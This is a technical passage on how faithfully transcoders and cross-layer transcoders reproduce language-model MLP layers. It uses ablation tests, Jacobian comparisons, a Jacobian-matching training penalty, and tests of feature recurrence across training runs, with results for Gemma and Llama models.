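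Their practical standard also depends on the use. Someone who edits a model can perhaps accept a few odd outputs, but a safety team may be interested in the very inputs where an explanation fails. Such a team would combine pieces that matter in different situations, which is unlike using either random masks or the worst possible ones. A suitable test would keep the pieces important for one text, put back those important for another, and repeat this for many pairs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a similar way to improve the search, by concentrating on combinations of pieces that are important for other texts in the batch.

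The current test may also be too strict. Each piece is a very simple matrix, and one mechanism may need several. If A and B belonged to the same mechanism, they would cancel harmlessly as a unit, but the search can remove one and keep the other. Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces only after training, so the search can't take the groups into account. They don't know how much difference this makes.

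This test reveals little about transcoders because an inactive feature already contributes nothing. Removing it can't change the output, even if the feature has memorised a training example. Olah's comparison tests for such features on the inputs where they are active.

### Comparing responses to small changes

The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input:

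$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}$$

This table exposes the memorising feature in the absolute-value model. At the repeated point $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, \dots)$, with the constants used earlier ($k = 1$ and $b = 2$), the parts of the two Jacobians for the first three numbers are

$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

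Both models return (1, 1, 1) at this point, but in the transcoder each output depends on all three inputs, which is wrong.

The Jacobians can also match when the outputs differ. If a transcoder's estimate is always too high by the same amount, its Jacobian is identical to the original layer's. Like a perturbation test, this comparison therefore can't detect constant errors, which can change the chosen token when the top two are nearly tied.

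Olah also gives a reason to connect the Jacobian with mechanism. In a layer of ReLU neurons, it is a sum over the neurons that are active on the input:

$$J = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^{\top}$$

Here $e_i$ contains neuron $i$'s input weights and $d_i$ its output weights. Different sets of weights can do the same thing. For example, doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights has no effect on what the weights do, and neither does reordering the neurons. The sum also stays the same under these changes, so it describes what the weights do regardless of how they are written.

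Two procedures that agree on every input near some point also have the same Jacobian there. The lookup formula and the two-step formula for combining two XORs agree for all inputs between −1 and 1, so comparing how the final answer responds to the four original inputs could not distinguish them. Comparing only the second layer would, because the original's second layer responds to the first layer's results, while the CLT has no active features there and its response is zero. The comparison therefore has to be made layer by layer. This is straightforward for per-layer transcoders, but a CLT's estimate for one layer also draws on features that read earlier layers, so its Jacobian can't be computed with respect to a single layer's input.

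### Training a transcoder to match the Jacobian

Olah adds a penalty for the squared difference between the two tables. Calculating every entry would be very expensive in a large model, so he estimates the total from random vectors $v$:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\, \|J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{TC}}v\|^2$$

The left side is the sum of the squared differences. On the right, $Jv$ is a layer's response to a tiny push in the direction $v$, which a computer can calculate without filling in the whole table. The equation holds if the entries of $v$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Training with this penalty is therefore like running a perturbation test with a tiny random push at every step.

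In the example above, the tables differ by 1 in six places, so the full penalty is 6. Suppose each entry of $v$ is 1 or −1 at random. If all three entries have the same sign, the squared difference in response is 12, and otherwise it is 4. The entries all match a quarter of the time, so the average is $0.25 \times 12 + 0.75 \times 4 = 6$, the same as the full penalty.

The penalty removed the memorising feature, but the features for the three individual numbers each still responded slightly to the wrong inputs. Olah also describes two difficulties with the method.

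One is gradient masking, a problem known from research on adversarial attacks, in which training produces misleading derivatives. Take the feature

$$0.01 \times \text{ReLU}(100x - 99.99)$$

At $x = 1$ its activation is 0.01 and it adds only 0.0001 to the output, but the slope of that contribution is 1. Features like this could correct a transcoder's Jacobian while the memorising feature continued to produce the output. A penalty on total activation hardly discourages them because they are barely active, but Olah reports that the tanh penalty helps significantly. He also suggests penalising each feature's own contribution to the Jacobian. Larger perturbations would also expose this feature, since it switches off when $x$ falls below 0.9999.

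The other difficulty is superposition. Suppose a concept occupies ten neurons that also help to represent other concepts. When only this concept is present, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong direction of response and nine weak ones that come from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that matched all ten directions would be copying interference, so he wants a closer match but not a perfect one. This is essentially the objection to complete adversarial robustness, and it leaves the same problem of deciding how much disagreement is harmless.

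### The Jacobians of real transcoders

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures this agreement in published transcoders for language models, but doesn't train any to improve it. It treats each Jacobian as one long list of numbers and calculates the cosine similarity between the MLP's list and the transcoder's. The comparison covers six Gemma Scope transcoders on models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using 64 passages of web text.

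They also separated the features that closely copy a single neuron, which they call neuron features. A feature belongs to this group if both its input and output weights have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same neuron. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the results were:

| Features included | Similarity to the MLP's Jacobian |
|---|---|
| All | about 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | about 0.3 |
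| All others | about 0.05 |

With a slightly looser threshold, neuron features are only 8.9% of the features at this layer but account for 63.8% of all activations. The pattern is similar in the later layers of all six transcoders, except that the other features match the MLP somewhat better in the last few layers.

At a similarity of 0.3, the transcoder's Jacobian would account for only 9% of the squared size of the MLP's ($0.3^2$), even after the best possible rescaling. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a few dozen active features can't reproduce every direction in which a full MLP responds. But in late layers, keeping the same number of the MLP's own neurons gives a similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher, which the researchers find is most of the way to the theoretical maximum. Superposition and sparsity therefore don't explain the whole difference. This is consistent with the lower KL divergence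 of pruned neurons once researchers add a trained linear correction.

The result doesn't prove that all the other features are meaningless, because Jacobians describe very small changes and the difference between two words is large. Some transcoder features detect particular word pairs, such as "social security". On 1,500 such pairs, the selected transcoder feature's strongest example contained the right pair 75.6% of the time, while the selected neuron's almost never did. Such a feature might respond correctly when the whole word changes and still have the wrong slope at a single point. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* acknowledges that its Jacobian results don't cover larger interventions.

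One of its case studies does include an intervention on the features involved in addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work had traced much of the addition to 28 neurons at layer 18. The researchers found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream. Of these, 63 closely matched neurons' output weights and 24 matched less well.

| Contribution removed | Accuracy on addition |
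|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely matched features | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | No noticeable change |

The researchers' own figures cast doubt on their inference that the 24 weaker matches are artefacts of incomplete training. Removing the other 63 features lowers accuracy by 19 points and removing the 24 has no noticeable effect, but removing both groups lowers it by 64 points. The 24 evidently matter once the 63 are gone. They may act as a backup, or the model may tolerate one moderate loss but not two. As with pieces A and B, ablating one group alone can't show that it is unimportant.

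The researchers also looked briefly at two CLTs and found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron. The correlations ranged from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. They take this as tentative evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. However, a feature that correctly combined the work of several layers would also not resemble any single neuron.

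### Whether the same features return

If a transcoder recovers real parts of the original, one might expect a second training run to find the same parts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests this with pairs of transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differ only in their random starting weights. A feature counts as recurring if the other transcoder has a feature with similar input and output weights, again with a threshold of 0.7.

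| Features in the transcoder | Features that recur | Recurring features that copy a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 (74%) |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

In the transcoders with 256,000 features, 89% of neuron features recur, but only about 3% of other features do. Making the transcoder about 30 times as large raises the number of recurring features only from 9,800 to 22,000. The MLP has 20,480 directions, counting each of its 10,240 neurons once for positive and once for negative activations.

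These transcoders keep a fixed number of features active. In transcoders that use JumpReLU thresholds instead, about 67,000 of 262,000 features recurred, and only 13,000 were neuron features. So at least 54,000 features recurred without copying a neuron, and the researchers don't explain what these represent. This exception is important because the Gemma Scope transcoders also use JumpReLU.

Unfinished training may account for some of the instability. In the first type of transcoder, the features that don't copy neurons had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their own random starting weights, so many had moved only partway from them. When the researchers started the features at the neurons' directions instead, training reached the same loss faster, and the share of features whose input weights resembled a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%. The reconstruction loss therefore doesn't determine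 which features a transcoder learns, and two equally accurate transcoders can suggest quite different mechanisms.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran a similar test on their small model by matching each feature or piece with its closest counterpart from another run and averaging the similarities.

| Method | Training target | Average best similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders | Each MLP's output | 0.81 |
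| Per-layer transcoders | Final predictions | 0.44 |
| CLTs | Each MLP's output | 0.61 |
| CLTs | Final predictions | 0.35 |
| Parameter decomposition | Final predictions under masks | 0.48 to 0.52 |

Both kinds of transcoder are much less consistent when trained only to match the final predictions. One would expect this if many different sets of features can produce nearly the same next-token probabilities, but fewer can match every layer.

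Consistency across runs is a poor measure of faithfulness by itself. A repeated passage in the training data could lead every run to learn the same memorising feature, even if the original model has nothing like it. Conversely, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, so two runs can differ without either being wrong.
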